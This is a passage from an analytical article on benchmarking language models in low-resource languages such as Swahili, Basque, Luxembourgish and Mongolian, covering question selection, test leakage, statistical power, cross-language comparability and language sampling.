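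Borrowing the estimates from English solves only part of the problem. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted an item response model separately in each language to the answers of about 100 small language models on MGSM and Global MMLU. In MGSM, agreement between languages was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.18 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Global MMLU, they selected half of the questions within each language and subject, then compared how the half and the full set ranked new models. The median correlation between the two rankings was 1.00 when they selected by difficulty alone and 0.83 when they also considered discrimination. All the questions were translations and all the language models had under 20 billion parameters, so questions originally written in each language, or stronger models, might behave differently.

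Dhar and colleagues also found that 69% of the Swahili questions they checked in Global MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English, even after allowing for the general difficulty of Swahili. Parallel questions are therefore less equivalent than they look. But the translations may not be at fault, because small models that read Swahili badly will struggle most with questions that contain rare words.

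### Choosing questions on which current models differ

A simpler kind of selection is to drop the questions that every model answers correctly. This makes the test cheaper to run and review, but it adds no evidence about which model is better. Suppose two models disagree on 21 of 307 questions, with one right on 14 of them and the other on 7. The first model leads by 2.3 percentage points. Dropping 85 questions that both got right increases the lead to 3.2 points, but the 21 disagreements are the same, and two equally good models would still split them at least this unevenly 19% of the time.

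Selection can also narrow what a test covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that keeping only the questions a model fails can remove from the test whole skills that the model has mastered. Selection removed all the pre-primary questions and 80% of the discourse questions from the Swahili test, though it had few of either. The test therefore can't show whether a weak model outside the panel lacks the most basic knowledge.

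The choice of questions can also change how models rank. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that questions chosen because one model fails them can be unfairly hard for other models built on the same base. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) says that scoring models on questions chosen using their own answers is a form of circular analysis. Test-makers can avoid this by using one group of models to choose the questions and comparing a different group.

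Questions that distinguish between today's models may be too easy to distinguish between later ones. GPT-5.4 missed only three of the 135 Swahili questions, so even a model with a perfect score would beat it on just three questions, which gives a *p*-value of 0.25. The test therefore cannot establish that any future model is better than GPT-5.4, but models that fit on a phone still have plenty of room to improve their scores.

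Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judged 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks to be saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and those curated by experts less often. The exact count depends on an unusual decision to treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the benchmarks' order by saturation changed little.

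Test-makers can keep a test useful for longer by building a large bank of questions and choosing ones that match each model's ability. In a simulation by Hofmann and colleagues, the most informative questions shifted from very easy to very hard as a model improved. The easy Swahili questions that the script discarded could still be useful for testing models small enough to run on a phone.

### Expert time and recurring flaws

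Questions written by experts are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a collection of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million for law students and attorneys to label. In a small language, experts may also be hard to find. Valline and colleagues had three native speakers check only 100 examples of their generated Luxembourgish training data, because qualified people are scarce and costly. The speakers agreed only modestly on the quality of the language (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Adding reviewers may not settle which questions are good unless the reviewers have detailed instructions and practise on the same examples first.

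Test questions often need a second review. A native speaker dropped or edited 9% of the Swahili questions that a pedagogy expert had approved. Without this second review, models would have lost points for correct answers missing from the key.

Most of the Swahili questions that the first expert rejected tested a feature of the language that another question already covered. Such a question can be good on its own, but a model that answers one of the pair correctly will probably answer the other correctly too, so the second question adds little information.

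Reviewers can use models' answers to decide which questions to check first. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes MMLU questions on which some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. Such a question may have a wrong answer key or a second defensible answer. With ten models, this pattern will often be a false alarm, but checking a few sound questions takes little time.

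### Copyright and secrecy

Copyright generally protects a textbook's sentences and exercises but not the facts about grammar in them. A test made from a textbook's sentences, like the Mongolian one, may therefore need the publisher's permission, depending on the country and how much it copies. Writing new questions about the same facts, as Lelièvre and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem, but each new question could introduce a mistake.

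Published questions can also end up in training data, and a model may then recall the answers. If a model that would otherwise score 60% has memorised a random tenth of the questions, its expected score is 64%. That four-point gain is nearly as large as the five-point leads test-makers often want to detect. To limit leakage, Lelièvre and colleagues published only 20 questions per language and share the rest with researchers on request. The Luxembourgish exams are not public.

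Comparing a model's scores on the 20 published questions and the 115 withheld ones would probably reveal only extensive leakage. For a model that scores around 50%, the gap would have to be about 24 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The comparison could detect that a model had memorised all 20 published answers, but probably not that it had memorised five.

Keeping a test private makes its mistakes harder to find. Anyone can see the stray punctuation in the published Mongolian questions, but an outsider can't check whether a faulty answer key explains the strange B1 reading scores in Luxembourgish. Private questions also don't stay fully private, since testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear sign that private tests stay useful for longer, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Publishing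 which questions each model got right, but not the questions, would allow paired comparisons with little risk of leaking the test.

### Uses that a small test supports

A small test works well when the difference between models is large. Gemma 4 12B beat Gemma 3 12B by 26 points on the Swahili questions, which is more than four standard errors even without pairing. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the written answers of two models in 23 languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. They found a significant difference with a few Hebrew prompts but not with 300 Chinese prompts. The number of questions a test needs therefore depends on the models as well as the language.

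Choosing between the two best phone-sized models in Swahili is harder. Qwen3.5 9B got 70 questions right and Gemma 4 E2B got 55, a lead of 11 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. If there were only 45 questions that just one model got right, 30 for Qwen and 15 for Gemma, the *p*-value would be about 0.04. The published totals do not show how many such questions there were.

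A small test can also rule out a model. A school that wants 90% accuracy on questions like these can reject Qwen3.5 9B, because the upper end of its margin of error is about 60%.

Small tests are also useful for finding faults. If a model makes a certain kind of mistake in 2% of its answers, and any question can trigger it, a test of 135 questions has a 93% chance of producing at least one example, compared with 11% for a test of six. A developer who has an example can look for the cause without knowing exactly how common the mistake is.

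## What a study of one language says about others

Sainz and colleagues write that their Basque findings "likely generalize to many similarly-resourced languages". Lothritz and Cabot believe that researchers could apply their method to other low-resource languages, but they accept that their conclusions may hold only for Luxembourgish. A finding could carry over to another language even if a score of 60% didn't mean the same in both. For example, training on text in the language being tested could improve a model's Basque and its Swahili, even if nobody could say which language the model was better at.

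### How the languages differ

| | Basque | Luxembourgish | Mongolian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative with much text | None | German | None | None |
| Script | Latin | Latin | Cyrillic or traditional | Latin |
| Word structure | Many endings | Fairly few endings | Many endings | Many prefixes and some endings |
| Status | Official in part of Spain | Official in Luxembourg | Official in Mongolia | National language of Kenya and Tanzania |

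Luxembourgish is an unusual case because it is closely related to German, so a model that knows German can often work out a Luxembourgish answer. Lothritz and Cabot chose many of their models because they support German or Dutch. German also causes errors, such as wrong genders, mistranslated words and switches between the two languages. The same models would probably score lower in an equally small language with no widely spoken relative. Crimean Tatar is more comparable to Luxembourgish, since models mixed it with Turkish in their answers.

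A language's word structure affects which tests are possible. Swahili marks the plural at the start of a noun (*kitabu* "book", *vitabu* "books"), while Basque adds endings (*etxe* "house", *etxeetatik* "from the houses"). Verb endings limited the fill-the-gap questions that Zhang and colleagues could make in Mongolian, and the many prefixes on Swahili verbs would cause similar problems.

Sainz and colleagues base their claim on the amount of text. Basque ranks about 50th in Common Crawl, and they argue that many languages are in a similar position. But more than 100 of the 160 languages that Common Crawl's language detector recognises have less text than Basque, as do most of the thousands it doesn't recognise. The main finding for Basque was that training on text in the language is essential. Models trained without any Basque data scored up to 12 points lower on the tests and more than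 300 points lower in the speakers' vote. The same may well be true of a language with a hundredth as much text, but its speakers could not collect 4.3 million documents to train a model on.

All four languages also have official status, which brings schoolbooks, exams and news sites. Researchers need such materials to build these tests, so the languages they can study this way are better supported than most.

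### Findings that recur

| Finding | Where it appears | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models do well and most small models do badly | All four languages | The same is true of most tests in any language |
| Models with similar scores on another test differ widely in the language | Basque, Mongolian, Swahili | The Luxembourgish study had no such comparison |
| Training on text in the language raises scores | Basque, Luxembourgish | Some of the Luxembourgish gain came from learning the answer format |
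| Test scores match speakers' preferences | Basque | In Luxembourgish, an AI judge took the place of speakers |
| Grammar is harder than vocabulary | Luxembourgish | The Mongolian results point the other way, but many word-order questions may be flawed |
| Idioms and words unique to the language are especially hard | Luxembourgish | Only 27 questions |

The second finding, that models with similar English scores can score very differently in another language, is the most useful for choosing a model. The results of Lelièvre and colleagues show this in Swahili. Qwen3.5 9B scored 91.7% on their English questions and Grok-4.20 scored 89.8%, but on the Swahili questions Qwen scored 51.9% and Grok 85.2%. The same pattern appears in three unrelated languages and three kinds of test, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test.

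In Basque, a language exam and translated MMLU ranked two models in opposite orders. This one case is enough to show that translated MMLU is not always a reliable guide to language ability, whatever the results in other languages. Finding out how often the two kinds of test disagree requires results from more languages.

Even testing a finding in four languages tells us little about how often it holds across languages. Suppose that it holds in a share *q* of the world's languages and that researchers pick four at random. The chance that it holds in all four is *q*⁴, which is above 5% for any *q* above about 0.47. A finding that holds in all four could therefore still fail in half of all languages. If it held in 20 out of 20, *q* would have to be at least 0.86 by the same 5% threshold. Researchers did not pick these four languages at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

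### The gap between Swahili and English

Lelièvre and colleagues report group averages that are 12 to 23 points lower in Swahili than in English, with the largest gap among models small enough to run on a phone. The Swahili and English scores come from different questions, and the way a script selected those questions affects the size of the gap.

As an extreme example, suppose the script had kept only questions that exactly five of the ten panel models answered correctly. The panel would then average 50% in both languages, no matter how bad the models' Swahili was, and the gap would disappear.

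The actual selection was milder. The script left out 16 questions to which at least one model gave an unreadable answer, leaving 370 English and 298 Swahili candidates. It then removed the 217 English questions (59%) and 85 Swahili questions (29%) that all ten models had answered correctly.

A rough calculation puts them back. If a model answered all the removed easy questions correctly and would score the same on the other 153 English questions as on the final test, its score on the full set would be

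(217 + 153 × final score)/370

For Swahili, the formula is (85 + 213 × final score)/298. Applied to the group averages, these give:

| Where the model can run | English, full set | Swahili, full set | Gap, full set | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 96% | 85% | 11 points | 12 points |
| Workstation | 84% | 58% | 26 points | 20 points |
| Phone or tablet | 78% | 46% | 32 points | 23 points |

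The gap hardly changes for strong models, which also answer most of the harder English questions correctly. For weak models it grows by several points, so the published figures may understate how much worse small models are in Swahili. Small models outside the panel might miss some of the easy questions, but the gap for phone-sized models would still be larger than the published 23 points if they answered the same share of those questions correctly in both languages and that share was above about 69%.

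The full sets don't reliably measure the gap in models' ability between English and Swahili either. The English set may contain more easy questions because models know English better, or because its sources, which included scoring guidance for a phonics check, led to simpler questions. The Swahili sources included two grammars for learners of the language. If the Swahili questions are inherently harder, the true gap could be smaller than the published one.

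Giving each test to primary teachers who speak the language would help settle this. If teachers averaged 95% on the English test and 85% on the Swahili test, the tests could account for about ten points of the gap. The researchers' informal estimate covers only Swahili teachers.

### Making scores comparable

The easiest remedy is to use a shared grid, as Lelièvre and colleagues do, with the same areas of language and school levels for every language so that the sets of questions "remain comparable". The grid can ensure that both tests cover word forms and sentence structure, but not that the questions are equally hard. For example, a question about Swahili noun classes can fall in the same cell as one about English plurals, even if their difficulty differs.

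An exam scale such as A1 to C2 ties scores to what people can do in a language. A model that passes B2 in one language and only A2 in another is probably better at the first, if the exam boards apply the levels in the same way. But the levels describe difficulty for human learners, which may not match difficulty for a model. Few low-resource languages have such exams, and the exams' owners may restrict access, as they do for Luxembourgish.

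Using the same templates in several languages, as MultiBLiMP does for verb agreement, keeps the form of the questions the same. Once the program is written, adding a language takes little work if somebody has already annotated sentences in that language. But the method covers only what the languages share. MultiBLiMP can't test Chinese, where verbs don't change with the subject, and the method misses difficulties found in only one language.

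A shared format can also fail to test the language at all. *Linguini* (Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues, 2024) contains 894 questions on 75 languages from a linguistics contest for school pupils. Each puzzle supplies the examples needed to work out the answer, so it tests reasoning. Without the examples, Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 24% to 1%.

Anchor items are questions that appear in every language's test and link the scores. *Global PIQA* shows why they are useful, although its makers did not design it for this purpose. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built the test in two parts. The native part has 100 two-option questions in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of them concern local foods, customs or other cultural matters. The parallel part has 103 four-option questions about everyday reasoning in 131 varieties, which native speakers corrected after machine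 translation. The table gives the best score that any model reached in four African languages, with a correction for guessing:

| Language | Parallel | Native | Parallel, corrected | Native, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Models score much higher in Isoko than in Lingala on the native questions, but lower on the parallel questions. *Global PIQA* attributes the lower native scores in Lingala and Malagasy to weaker cultural knowledge, but also notes that the native questions vary substantially in difficulty. The Isoko result suggests that this variation is large, because a model that does poorly on simple everyday questions in a language is unlikely to have near-perfect knowledge of its speakers' customs. Either the native Isoko questions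 are much easier, or something is wrong with the translated ones.

Finding good anchors is hard. If a model scores lower in Swahili than in English, a tester can't tell from the scores alone whether the model is less able in Swahili or the translated questions are harder. Test-makers can link two mathematics exams by giving both to the same pupils, because a pupil's mathematical ability is the same on both. Giving the same model a test in English and Swahili doesn't provide this link, because its ability may differ between the languages, and that difference is what the tester wants to measure.

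Dhar and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. Relative to these anchors, on average 48% of the other mathematics problems in MGSM and 32% of the questions in Global MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift in difficulty, including questions without a significant change, was enough to change the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. Linking scores across languages with only a few anchors could therefore be very misleading.

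The anchors may not be equally hard in both languages, even if their order of difficulty is the same. If translation made all of them slightly harder, the method would underestimate ability in Swahili. Bilingual speakers could check for this by answering both versions, but that would add to the cost.

The questions that translate most reliably may also reveal the least about language ability. Dhar and colleagues found that the order of difficulty was more stable in science and medicine than in other subjects. But the Karakalpak results in TUMLU suggest that physics questions used as anchors would mostly link the tests by what models know about physics. Short everyday passages are a better choice, though they also cause problems. *Global PIQA* dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of its language varieties use one verb for both. Two questions about compass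 directions were impossible in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language with no words for north, south, east or west.

### Choosing the languages

Related languages, such as the eight Turkic ones in TUMLU, have fairly similar grammar and vocabulary, so differences between their results are more likely to come from the script or the amount of text available. The relative difficulty of translated questions may also change less between similar languages. In Dhar and colleagues' results for MGSM, question difficulty had a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. However, a finding from a group of related languages may hold only within that group.

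To support a broader claim, researchers need languages that differ in features such as word order or the use of articles. Many claim this diversity without showing it. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers that described their languages as typologically diverse. Among the papers that listed their languages, the median number was 11. English, German, Russian and Finnish were the most common, and no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten papers. The least varied selection consisted of English, French and Spanish.

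Choosing one language from each family does not ensure a grammatically diverse sample. In *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) compared languages using Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features. For about a third of the languages, the most similar language belonged to a different family. The researchers propose choosing languages by their grammatical features instead. Their program starts with the language that differs most from all the others, then repeatedly adds the language that differs most from its closest match in the sample. About 20 languages cover most of the features in the database.

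They tested this method on a task in which models sort Bible verses into six topics, using results for 1,506 languages:

| Model | 20 commonly used languages | 20 random languages | 20 chosen by type | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 39.7% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| XLM-R, base | 56.8% | 13.0% | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| XLM-R, large | 59.7% | 12.4% | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| Glot500-m | 54.6% | 16.8% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

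Scores on commonly used languages greatly overstate the models' average across all languages. Random samples came about as close to that average as the sample chosen by type. However, the random figures are averages of ten draws, and a single draw would typically be off by a few points, so choosing by type may still be safer. The table also reflects differences in available text more than differences in grammar. Commonly used languages have far more text, which probably explains most of their lead. The models are older, and their averages over all languages are below the 17% expected from guessing among six topics, so they could do almost nothing in most languages.

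A sample of languages chosen by type may be impossible to use for tests built from textbooks or exams, because it will include languages that have neither. *Global PIQA* avoided this problem by recruiting speakers and offering them co-authorship, and it reached 19 language families. Its organisers found the speakers through online communities, research networks and personal contacts, so the selection of languages still depends on who was available. They also caution that more languages are not always better, and say that communities should decide whether and how to take part.

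### The case for studying one language

Many uses don't require a comparison between languages. A Kenyan publisher choosing a model to draft Swahili stories needs to know which one is best in Swahili, not whether 70% in Swahili is equivalent to 70% in Basque. All the candidates answer the same questions, so an unusually hard test lowers every score but mostly leaves the ranking intact.

Test-makers working in one language can also ask questions that no translation could produce, such as those about the Luxembourgish final *n* or Basque endings. Parallel questions have to work in every language, so each new language can force test-makers to drop questions that worked in the others. *Global PIQA* dropped the sugar question from every language, including those with separate verbs for melting and dissolving.

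People who speak a language notice things that outsiders and models miss. One group of *Global PIQA* contributors spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that the wording sounded natural. The Tamil group had language models draft questions and found the results "consistently inadequate". Two other groups that used models for first drafts kept only 15% and 22% of the drafts.

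Studying one community can also produce evidence that would be impractical to collect in a broad survey. About 1,680 people took part in the Basque vote, and repeating that in 20 languages would require more than 30,000. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* also supports local work with its results for Chinese exam questions, but it found that institutions in China, India, Germany, the UK and the US produced at least 40% of the benchmarks it surveyed. If researchers mostly study languages spoken near them, single-language studies will leave the same gaps as convenience samples.

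A test's method can be reused in other languages even when its scores don't apply to them. To adapt their test to a new language, Lelièvre and colleagues replace the source books and rewrite the language-specific examples and grammar rules in the prompts, but keep the stages and the grid. A version for Quechua or Tamil would show whether small models that do well in English also fall far behind in that language, but not whether models know it better than Swahili.
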